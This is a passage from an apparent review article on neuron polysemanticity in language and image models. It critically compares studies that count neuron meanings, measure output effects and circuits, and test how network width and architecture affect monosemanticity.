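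To separate the features, Chaudhuri and colleagues added a small network to each encoder. They trained the encoders to keep the prediction accurate while preventing another network from telling which modality a signal came from. They left the fusion network's design unchanged. The method achieved the best results to date when some modalities were missing at test time. If it worked by separating features, as they argue, then sharing neurons between features had been harmful and unnecessary. But the retrained encoders may have helped for other reasons, and measures such as the model's error and the number of dimensions it used don't show how many meanings each neuron had.

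Robot research supports the capacity explanation, but mostly by assuming it. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It states that each coordinate of a layer's output mixes many quantities because the model represents far more quantities than the layer has coordinates. These appear to be coordinates of a residual stream, not neurons.

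*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) cautions that a robot can complete a task without a general understanding of it, so the model's internal representations need not form clean concepts that carry over to other situations. A neuron that responds to an odd collection of camera views and arm positions might then reflect a narrow behavior learned in training rather than several well-formed features sharing the neuron.

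## Counts of what neurons in trained models respond to

To count a neuron's meanings, researchers run many texts or images through a model, collect the inputs that activate the neuron, sort them into groups, and judge whether the groups are related. People, language models or clustering programs can do the sorting and judging. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, uses language-model agents to group a neuron's activating texts and explain each group separately. It separates one neuron's texts into a group about causes and a group about prepositions. These groups may still be related, since a preposition such as "from" can introduce a cause.

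### How the threshold changes the count

The number of things a neuron responds to depends on how strongly it must fire for an input to count. Cammarata's Titanic neuron also responds, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. Many of its further responses that looked unrelated came just before the word "boat". The analysis tool had missed this because it only considered earlier words.

Suppose such a neuron's activations range up to 10 and it fires on 1,000 tokens in a sample of text. Fifty of these tokens are about the Titanic, all with activations above 5, and the other 950 are about something else, all with activations below 5. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the choice of examples matters:

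| Examples the researcher looks at | Share about the Titanic |
|---|---|
| The 50 strongest | 100% |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range between 0 and 10 | about 50% |
| A random selection of all firings | 5% |

Studying only the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can miss its secondary meanings, but a random sample consists mostly of activations that may be too weak to matter. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which is a reason to focus on the extremes.

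A loose threshold can make almost any unit look polysemantic. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) called a unit polysemantic if it was among the 30% most active for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, the most active units for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. A unit that responds to any film review would add to this overlap, even though it has only one meaning. The study also measured positions in each layer's hidden state vector rather than neurons in the MLP layers.

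Haider and colleagues also found that a unit's activation strength tends to differ between topics. One unit responded moderately to news about computer chips, more strongly to technology stories with a business angle, and more weakly to technology stories that touched on sport or world affairs. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples might therefore describe it as a unit for the technology business.

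### The counts from 2023

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small language model with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. To find out how typical this was, one of the researchers scored a sample of neurons and sparse autoencoder features without knowing which were which. The score depended on how confident the rater was in an explanation, how specific the explanation was, and how well it fitted both the inputs that activated the neuron or feature and the output words it promoted.

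The researchers divided each activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them, because many neurons appear to have one meaning at their strongest activations but not at weaker ones. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not even form a hypothesis about what it represented. The median autoencoder feature scored 12. The sample was small, with 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features.

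In an automated study OpenAI published the same year, one language model wrote an explanation of each neuron from examples of its activity, and a model then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. Cammarata, who started the project, says about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the study's most generous measure. Bricken and colleagues point out that the study's test combined the strongest examples with random ones. A neuron that rarely fires is inactive on most random text, so for such neurons the test mainly measured whether an explanation could distinguish strong activations from none.

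Both studies measured how well a rater or language model could explain a neuron, not how many meanings the neuron has. A neuron with four unrelated meanings would score badly, but so would one with a single meaning that the rater or model failed to recognise. The low scores are therefore compatible with both widespread polysemanticity and the measurement explanation.

### Strong activations in a newer model

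Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons in Google's language model Gemma 3 4B with the features of a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns to imitate an entire MLP layer. They measured how easily a judge could tell one neuron's or feature's activating examples from those of another. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably lower on examples from the full activation range.

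This supports Bricken and colleagues' warning about top examples, but the threshold may again account for part of the gap. Many transcoder features closely match a single neuron but fire only about a third as often, so even the full range of such a feature leaves out many of the neuron's other responses.

Even strong activations can be hard to classify. The 4,096 strongest activations of one Gemma neuron included responses to "red", "transparent", "clear", "display", "visible", "appear" and "redirect". Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the separate clusters as a sign of polysemanticity. But most of these words relate to being seen, and "redirect" starts with the letters "red", so the neuron could have begun with one meaning and later come to respond to related words and spellings. Checking this would require a record of its training.

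The same neuron was active when the model translated the Russian word for "red", along with a neuron for colour words and a neuron for similar-sounding tokens such as "ted", "teddy" and "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski found that none of the three cleanly represented "red", and suggest, on what they call weak evidence, that the model represents it in superposition. A simpler possibility is that the last two neurons identify "red" together. Each has a fairly clear meaning, and "red" is one of the few words that fit both, so neither would need to be polysemantic.

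### A polysemanticity index for an image network

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar automated the whole procedure for ResNet-50, an image classifier. For each channel, a neuron that the network applies at every position in the image, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, converted each patch into a list of 512 numbers, and a clustering program sorted these lists into two to five groups. Gupta and Kumar then gave each channel three scores.

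**Separation (S)** measures how distinct the clusters are. For each patch, the program calculates (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other patches in its cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. With a = 1 and b = 10, the result is 0.9. S is the average of these values over all patches.

**Agreement with labels (Q)** measures how well the clusters match the classes of the images the patches came from. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

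**Distinctness (D)** measures how much better the best description of a cluster matches it than the second-best does, using CLIP similarity. If the two similarities are 0.30 and 0.24, the cluster scores 0.06. D is the average score over the clusters.

Some of this structure could arise by chance, so Gupta and Kumar compared each score with 20 scores from randomised data. They expressed the difference in standard deviations, z, and converted it to a number between 0 and 1:

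calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Calibration converts a score at chance to 0.5 and a score two standard deviations above chance to 0.88. The Polysemanticity Index is the product of the three calibrated scores, so it is 0.125 if all three are at chance and 0.68 if all three are two standard deviations above it.

The median channel in layer 4, the last block before classification, scored higher than three-quarters of the channels in layer 3. High-scoring channels in layer 3 tended to respond to textures and simple patterns such as fur or latticework, and those in layer 4 to dog faces, car wheels or bird wings. The top patches for one high-scoring channel in layer 4 were split almost equally between column-like structures and foliage. Gupta and Kumar conclude from the increase in scores with depth that polysemanticity is fundamental to abstraction.

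### Does the index support that conclusion?

The index does not measure how unrelated a channel's clusters are. D compares possible names for one cluster, not the meanings of different clusters. If a channel for dog faces had one cluster of spaniels and one of terriers, both could be easy to name and match the class labels, so the channel could score highly despite having one broad meaning. In the paper's example, a dog-face channel did receive a lower score, but its clusters differed in pose and viewpoint, not breed.

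Scores would therefore rise with depth even if channels only came to represent broader categories. Layer 4 is close to the output, where the network has to separate the classes, so clusters within its channels should match class labels better. Clusters of fur patches may match the labels poorly and be hard to name because fur appears in many classes. So both Q and D can increase without channels gaining more unrelated meanings.

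CLIP's similarity measure may also be unsuitable because it groups patches by what they show, which need not be the property that the channel detects. If a channel detected a V shape common to cats and cars, CLIP would probably put them in separate clusters. The results depended heavily on the settings. When Gupta and Kumar replaced CLIP's text encoder with another, the correlation between the old and new D scores was only 0.21. Using 40 patches per channel instead of 50 produced a ranking of channels that correlated only 0.42 with the original.

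The calibration of S has a more basic problem. Gupta and Kumar created the random comparison data by rotating all of a channel's patches together in CLIP's space. As they note, rotation doesn't change distances, and S depends only on distances, so the rotated patches should have the same S as the originals, apart from small numerical differences and chance variation in the clustering. Yet S alone perfectly separated real channels in layer 4 from the random data. The procedure they describe can't explain this separation, so it is not good evidence of real clusters.

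Gupta and Kumar also pasted new patches into images at the positions that most strongly activated ten high-scoring channels. Patches from the same cluster raised the activation, while patches from the channel's other clusters lowered it. They took this to confirm that the clusters matter to the channel. But a channel with two meanings should respond strongly to examples of either, so the drop is hard to reconcile with polysemanticity, unless the pasted patches did not fit their new surroundings.

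Even if layer 4 does contain more polysemantic channels, a faulty architecture could be the cause. Cammarata argues this about the late layers of InceptionV1, after retraining that network with a better design. A shortage of channels doesn't explain the difference between the layers, because layer 4 of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels and layer 3 has 1,024, although layer 4 applies them at fewer positions. Comparing two layers of one trained network also can't show that a network needs polysemantic neurons to form abstractions.

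### Words with several meanings

Language models introduce another complication, because a neuron that fires on both a financial bank and a river bank might simply detect the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated word form from meaning by comparing four kinds of sentence pairs:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" for money in both sentences | "bank" for money in one, for a river in the other |
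| **Different word** | "bank" in one, a synonym in the other | "bank" in one, an unrelated word in the other |

Researchers tested nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters on 407 nouns and verbs, taken from sentences in which people had labeled each word's sense. They measured how similar the MLP activations were between pairs of word uses. In every model, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

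Ait Hou and Hwa express the difference as a ratio:

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − both different)

If sharing a word adds w to the similarity, sharing a meaning adds m, and the two effects are additive, then R equals (w − m)/(w + m). Word form then accounts for (1 + R)/2 of the combined effect. In GPT-2, R falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, which lowers the share due to word form from about 87% to 65%. This decline makes sense because a model has to process the surrounding words before it can distinguish between a word's meanings.

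These percentages describe the similarity of whole layers, not the share of neurons that are polysemantic. Ait Hou and Hwa also found that about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated neurons flagged as polysemantic by a standard score shared a word form. That figure applies only to words with several senses, so we can infer little from it about neurons that respond to, for instance, both car fronts and Korean text. When they corrected the score for word form, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 no longer counted as polysemantic.

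Ait Hou and Hwa consider that correction conservative because it covers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. But their category of "sense-blind" units, which respond similarly to both senses of a word, may be too broad. One such unit, a sparse autoencoder feature, responded similarly to both senses of 232 different words and fired on almost half of all inputs. They say it encodes word form, but a unit that responds to so many words can't be a detector for any one of them. Words with several senses therefore explain some apparent polysemanticity in GPT-2, but most of the flagged neurons stayed flagged.

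### Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B

The highest estimate of single-meaning neurons comes from Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. The audit counted neuron poles, which means that it treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units:

| What the pole responds to | Approximate share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | 90% |
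| Two related jobs | 7% |
| Not yet understood | 2–4% |

Cammarata reports similar results for other models, both dense and mixture-of-experts, including some with trillions of parameters. Cammarata also examined strong activations more closely in smaller samples and found that about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures.

Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on the depth of the layer, the threshold for weak activations and what counts as a single thing. Lowering the threshold tends to add related meanings. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Cammarata distrusts a standard cut-off for all neurons, preferring to use each neuron's own range of activations. Cammarata included an overall figure mainly because early readers wanted one.

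An audit like this is most convincing if the raters could have reached the opposite conclusion. The table has no category for two clear but unrelated jobs, and the main category allows offshoots, so the result depends heavily on how readily a rater accepts two responses as related. A rater could classify the "red" and "transparent" neuron as having one main job with offshoots, as having two related jobs, or as polysemantic.

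Counting poles separately also makes it easier for a neuron to qualify as monosemantic. In Lecomte and colleagues' toy network, "dog" and "aeroplane" could share a neuron by using opposite signs. Cammarata's method would treat that neuron as two poles with one meaning each, although the whole neuron has two unrelated meanings. Gated neurons, which real models such as Gemma use, can have the same problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that at high activations, the positive and negative sides of a gated neuron respond to two input directions nearly at right angles, so their meanings can be unrelated.

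Later layers can distinguish the two poles by the sign of the activation, which is a good reason to treat them separately. For interpreting a network, two clear poles may be as useful as two clear neurons. But the capacity explanation concerns how many features a layer can hold. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons and therefore 20,480 poles. If many of its neurons used their two poles for unrelated features, the layer would need fewer neurons because features would share them, even if every pole had only one meaning.

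The median score of 0 in 2023 and the 90% of poles with one main job in 2026 come from different tests, so comparing them does not show how much neurons have changed. Bricken and colleagues scored explanations across the whole activation range of neurons in a one-layer model with 512 neurons, while Cammarata assigned jobs to the separate poles of neurons in a far larger model. Cammarata credits both newer models and better tools. To separate the two, someone would have to apply the same test to both models.

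### Do the same overlaps recur across models?

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal in the Noise* that some overlaps between apparently unrelated features recur across language models. This counts against the idea that chance alone determines which meanings share a neuron, because independently trained models should then have few overlaps in common.

Neurons differ considerably between training runs. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer models that differed only in their random seeds, and matched each neuron to its closest counterpart in the other model. The median correlation between their activations was 0.46, compared with 0.72 for sparse autoencoder features. Features were therefore more similar across the two models than neurons were, which both the capacity and the training-accident explanations allow for. Overlaps that recur across models do not show that a network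 needs them either, since models that learn from similar text may generalise in similar ways or combine the same features because those features seldom occur together.

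## Tests of what neurons contribute to a model's output

A list of the inputs that activate a neuron leaves out the neuron's effect on the model's output. An MLP neuron in a transformer adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream whatever input activates it. A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs may therefore still have a single function.

### One output for unrelated triggers

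Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps produce "John" when the model completes two unrelated facts: the name of the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires, of the kind that much earlier research relied on, doesn't mention John.

The description "the name John comes next" covers both of the neuron's triggers, password software and the New Testament, and predicts new ones, such as a question about Lennon's first name. Someone who looked only at the triggers would call the neuron polysemantic. The stricter test of Barez and colleagues doesn't settle whether it is, because the result depends on how the concepts are defined. If switching the neuron off weakens both answers, the neuron has two meanings when the concepts are "password cracker" and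 "Gospel author", but one when the concept is "John".

Llama's neurons are gated, which complicates the idea of a single output:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

Here g and u are two weighted sums of the residual stream, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. If g is 4 and u is −2, the activation is about −7.9, so the neuron adds −7.9 times its output vector w. If g is −4, SiLU(g) is only about −0.07, so the gate is nearly closed and the neuron adds very little unless u is large.

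When the John neuron's gate is open, its activation is always negative, so it adds a positive multiple of −w, which promotes "John". A gated neuron whose activation can be either strongly positive or strongly negative can make two different contributions, but only one at a time.

### How often neurons add two unrelated concepts at once

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to interpret output vectors. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the lens to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a network's later activity changes when an earlier number changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one linear map per layer. Applying the map to a neuron's output vector indicates which words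 the vector tends to promote.

A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. This agrees with Linsefors's argument that heavy sharing in MLP neurons would cause too much noise.

Researchers tested their interpretations of neurons by switching the neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. A moved output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Without this consistency, a neuron whose output is a single fixed vector could still have several functions, because that vector could have one effect on layer 10 and an unrelated effect on layer 25.

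The 1% figure counts cases, not neurons, and includes only cases in which both concepts appear together. Suppose a gated neuron fires 1,000 times, adding w for Korean text on 500 occasions and −w for academic citations on the other 500. The neuron has two unrelated meanings, but it would contribute nothing to the 1% because it never adds both concepts at once. The finding is therefore strong evidence against polysemanticity in which a neuron adds two concepts at once, but little evidence about neurons whose meaning changes with the occasion.

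The J-lens can also miss things. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy values from some token positions corrupt its average, and developed a version that mostly discards the groups of positions with poor results. Even without noise, averaging can hide a large effect that occurs in few contexts. If a vector raises the score for "John" by 1 in every context and the score for "copper" by 10 in one context out of 100, its average effect is 1 on "John" but only 0.1 on "copper". Switching the neuron off would reveal the larger effect, but only on a prompt where it occurs. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the concepts a model can put into words rest on a much larger amount of automatic processing, some of which a lens built for words may not detect.

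Shone and Dunlap also examined how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, as one would expect if each fact drew on several broad neurons. Researchers had treated the need to change many neurons as a sign that individual neurons are unreadable.

In a companion post, Shone and Dunlap steered models with neurons' output vectors about as well as trained steering methods do. If those vectors had been arbitrary mixtures, adding one should have pushed the model in several directions. However, they chose the neurons by what made them fire and what they appeared to promote, so the result shows that readable neurons exist but not how common they are.

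### Several concepts inside one output vector

By contrast, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes most MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-2B as polysemantic. It splits each neuron's weights into parts called vocabulary channels.

Avrahamy and colleagues first convert a weight vector into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. If the vector strongly promotes a few words and barely affects the rest, the scores have high kurtosis. Their program searches for a vector close to the original whose scores have higher kurtosis, and saves it as a channel. It then hides the words that contributed most and searches again, up to 50 times. They applied this method to output vectors and to the input weights that control the gate.

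For each input channel tested, a language model wrote 40 texts that matched the channel's description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the neuron fired significantly more strongly on the matching texts. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. Removing a channel from a neuron's weights selectively weakened the neuron's response to that channel's inputs or its promotion of that channel's words.

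A neuron can therefore contain several separable parts, but those parts may be related. A neuron for "any vehicle" could yield separate channels for cars, trams and lorries, especially since the program hides each channel's words before it looks for the next. Much of the disagreement with Shone and Dunlap may be about which parts count as related and how weak a part can be and still be included.

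Avrahamy and colleagues also compared random neurons with neurons that earlier researchers had found to promote a single concept. The median single-concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. Most neurons thus affect the vocabulary less selectively than a typical single-concept neuron. Polysemanticity could explain this, but a neuron with one broad meaning would also spread its influence over more words.

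*Darkness Visible* (2026), a study of the last layer of the language model GPT-2, gives a much less favourable count of 27 neurons that people can understand individually, all of which help to control how the layer processes its input. It classifies about 3,040 others as entangled because they encode knowledge spread over many neurons. Like the low scores from 2023, this count measures how hard the neurons are to understand, not how many meanings they have.

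### A neuron's roles within the network

Tigges and colleagues studied neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. Each time a neuron fired, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it to fire and which later neurons used its output. They grouped firings with similar causes and uses into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect on the model. The rest had only a few important modes.

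Defining modes by function changes what counts as polysemantic. If a neuron fires on two unrelated topics but receives and sends signals in much the same way for both, its firings may fall into one mode. Its firings on a single topic may fall into two modes if it receives and sends signals in two different ways. Tigges and colleagues treat the similarity of the activating texts as a secondary question.

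Some neurons remained polysemantic even under this approach. Tigges and colleagues conclude that a neuron's important firings have a small set of functions, which is weaker than claiming that every neuron has one meaning. In one example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for "Tornado". The two words end in the same letters, so the neuron might have generalised from one word to another with a similar spelling, as Cammarata's account would predict. The capacity explanation would also allow this pairing, since the two words seldom occur together.

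The study also tested whether weak activations matter. In each layer, the model's router sends each token to a few blocks of neurons, called experts. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations among the chosen experts' 4,096 neurons and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability, rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, this rise would lower the typical probability of the correct token from about 13.5% to 12.8%.

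Removing most weak activations therefore makes the model only modestly worse on average, which supports part of the measurement explanation. But the average can hide a large effect on rare inputs, and a weak secondary meaning might matter only for those.

Finally, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a description of each neuron and used the descriptions in three tests.

- **Prediction.** A judge model used the description to tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text, with 95% accuracy.
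- **Simulation.** Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions. Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage that the test allowed a simulation to repair. This covered strong activations only.
- **Writing new text.** From the description, a model could write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

The prediction test is the easiest of these to pass, because most random text has nothing to do with a neuron's topic. A description can also score well while omitting one of the neuron's meanings. Suppose half of the test passages make the neuron fire, and a tenth of those involve an unrelated second meaning. A judge who knew only the main meaning could still get 95% of the passages right. A description can even list two unrelated meanings and predict both well, so good predictions show that a neuron can be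 described, but not that it has only one meaning.

The new texts are better evidence that a description identifies something that drives the neuron, but they can't show that nothing else drives it. A sharper test of the claim that polysemantic neurons are essential would be to suppress only a neuron's unrelated secondary modes and measure the effect.

### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers often look for the circuit behind a behaviour, the small set of units that produces it. Many build circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether neurons would do as well, using Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be "does", not "do".

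They scored each neuron by how much its activation contributed to the model's preference for the correct verb. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons, fixed all the others at their average activation, and measured

faithfulness = (circuit's preference − preference with all neurons fixed) / (full model's preference − preference with all neurons fixed)

If the full model favours the correct verb by 5 points, the circuit favours it by 4.8, and the model with every neuron fixed favours it by 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 4.8/5, or 0.96. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons (32 layers of 14,336) were enough to bring faithfulness close to 1. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller at the same faithfulness.

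Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons were less favourable to neurons. Researchers had often analysed the MLP layer's output, where the contributions of all its neurons are added together. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before that step, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap by replacing the usual scoring method with RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers while tracing each neuron's influence.

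Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups:

| Group | Example of a neuron's description |
|---|---|
| Capital | Washington, D.C. |
| State | statehood |
| Dallas | various Texas locations |
| Texas | (the group's role in the circuit) |
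| Say a capital | "is" when referring to state capitals |
| Say Austin | words ending in "un" |

Changing the activations of any group except "State" changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name a different state's capital. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

These interventions show that, on these questions, the neurons do what their groups suggest. The 23 neurons are weaker evidence about neurons in general, because Arora and colleagues selected them for their clear descriptions and left the other 234 unexplained. Even a clear description can miss part of a neuron's role. One of the chosen neurons is described as "words ending in 'un'", which doesn't suggest Austin. The neuron may respond to similar sounds, or the describer may have seen only some of its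 triggers.

### Needing few neurons and having one meaning

A small circuit shows that few neurons matter for a task. It doesn't show that those neurons matter only for that task. One of the 200 neurons for verb agreement could also belong to a circuit for chemical formulas. Two invented networks show that a network's need for few neurons and its neurons' having one meaning can come apart completely:

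| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 50 | 100 |
| Meanings per neuron | 2, unrelated | 1 |
| Features present in each input | 1 | 60 |
| Neurons needed for each input | 1 (2%) | 60 (60%) |

Every neuron in network A is polysemantic, yet the network needs only one of them at a time. The capacity explanation predicts this combination, since sharing neurons does the least harm when few features occur together. The use of so few neurons therefore can't distinguish that explanation from its rivals, but it is evidence against codes in which many neurons jointly represent each feature, as in the constructions of Hänni and colleagues.

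The inneratom-ai study of how many neurons a model needs per token covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. The study used the 2.9% rise in loss from Tigges and colleagues as a fixed limit and measured how many of the strongest activations each model had to keep to stay within it.

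The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four dense families, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed for each token still rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
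| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are far above the 200 neurons of Arora and colleagues because the tests had different requirements. The verb circuit had to choose between two words, while the other neurons stayed at their average activity. The models in the larger study had to predict ordinary text with all the weaker activations set to zero. Ranking neurons by activation strength may also keep some that have little effect on the output.

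A larger model might use more neurons on each token because it detects more features of the text, so using more neurons doesn't show that its neurons are more polysemantic.

inneratom-ai also recalculated the figure for the model that Tigges and colleagues tested. Besides the experts that the router chooses, this model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it intact. Counting its neurons raises the share kept from 7.8% to about 18%, which fits a shared expert of roughly 512 neurons per layer, since (320 + 512)/(4,096 + 512) ≈ 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same limit. The model still uses a small minority of its active neurons, but the original figure made it look sparser than it is.

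The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a neuron would respond to both saucepans and car fronts, but the router sends its expert only text about cooking, the neuron will fire only on saucepans in normal use. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. Grouping the same tokens with an ordinary clustering program made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the effect came from sorting the tokens.

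The neuron in this example arguably does have one meaning in the running model, because the second response never occurs. But that would be partly due to the router, so results from expert neurons may not apply to dense models. Routing may explain less of the selectivity in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which the check did not cover, because the choice of expert there depends much less on which token is present.

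### The choice of test texts

Every result from running a model also depends on the texts researchers run through it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that this dependence is the central question for the claims of Tigges and colleagues. Interpretability is meant to help people anticipate new and harmful behaviour, so explanations have to work in unfamiliar situations. testingthewaters suggests that an explanation should at least help a researcher predict what the model will do better than the prompt alone would.

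The post proposes further tests on text such as random words, prompts that contain a new pattern for the model to learn, attempts to make a model ignore its safety training, and "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely. A neuron that responds only to Colorado in ordinary prose might respond to something else in one of these.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) points out that whether a neuron counts as responding to a concept can depend on both the inputs tested and the rule for turning activations into a verdict. For example, a researcher looking for neurons that detect the "for" loop in computer code also needs texts in which "for" is an ordinary word. A sample of existing text may by chance contain too few of these, and a neuron that responds to the word could then be mistaken for one that responds to the loop.

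This criticism applies especially to the finding that most neurons have one dominant mode, because a mode that never occurs in the sample can't appear in the results. A ten-billion-token corpus makes it less likely that a common meaning was missed, but it may contain few examples of the unusual prompts that testingthewaters lists. The criticism applies less to a neuron's output vector, which is part of its weights and stays the same whatever text the model reads, although the J-lens used to interpret the vector depends on an average over texts.

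inneratom-ai plans to have neurons labelled as a test of Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Such a study would measure meaning more directly than a count of the neurons each token needs, and its result would depend on the same choices of text and threshold.

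## Experiments that change a model's size or architecture

The most direct test of the capacity explanation is to change the number of neurons and retrain the network. If a shortage of neurons causes sharing, a smaller network should have more neurons that each represent several unrelated features. But a smaller network might instead drop features or merge related ones, so researchers also have to check what its neurons represent. Changing the architecture while keeping the size fixed tests the rival explanation that a design flaw causes sharing.

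### Wider toy networks

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger varied the number of neurons in a toy network with 512 known features. Each input held about eight of these features, compressed into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover all 512 values. For each neuron, the researchers calculated

r = response to its strongest feature / sum of its responses to all features

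They counted a neuron as monosemantic if r was above 0.999. This test is strict, since a neuron that responds at 1 to one feature and 0.01 to another has an r of 0.99 and fails.

Wider networks had more monosemantic neurons. The loss fell with width until there were more neurons than features, after which extra neurons mostly added to the number of monosemantic ones. Jermyn and colleagues also made some networks more monosemantic by initializing them with negative biases. With 16 to 128 neurons, this made no difference to the final loss. With 256 to 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse, and with more than 512 they did better. The researchers drew the "weakly-held" conclusion that polysemanticity is a response to having too few neurons.

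The small penalty at 256 to 512 neurons gives the same-size claim some support. Spare neurons made it possible for nearly every feature to have its own monosemantic neuron, but whether this happened depended on training. Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, depending on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At the highest rate in that comparison, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two.

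Even the networks steered towards single meanings kept a group of neurons that responded to most features. There were 33 of these neurons when the input had 32 numbers, 65 when it had 64, and 130 when it had 128, so their number depended on how far the input was compressed. They appeared in networks with twice as many neurons as features. Jermyn and colleagues found that they mainly adjust the network's confidence in its output. A neuron that responds to almost everything can therefore be useful even when the network has more neurons than features, though one could also say that adjusting confidence is its single meaning.

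Like the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, these networks had to recover every feature, so they gained nothing by merging similar ones.

### Retraining an image classifier

An image classifier can merge features wherever its labels allow. When Cammarata and others first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata has since retrained the network with the same size and training data, but with later architectural improvements introduced to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the last-layer neurons were easily interpretable.

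Better tools account for part of the difference between the two figures. The technology outlet Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an account of Cammarata's essay, reports that even the original network looks much clearer with newer tools. But Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and found its deep layers were still messy, so the design must matter too.

This does not entirely separate architecture from capacity. Cammarata writes that flaws in the design made the later layers "overflow". One possible reason is that InceptionV1 has no skip connections, which let information bypass a layer. Without them, each layer has to pass on everything the later layers need, including information it doesn't use itself. Skip connections, such as those in ConvNeXt, free neurons from that work, so the same number of neurons may be able to compute more.

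Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that all were broadly legible. Neurons in the smaller versions responded to broader categories, rather than to the mixtures of unrelated things that the capacity explanation predicts. The larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

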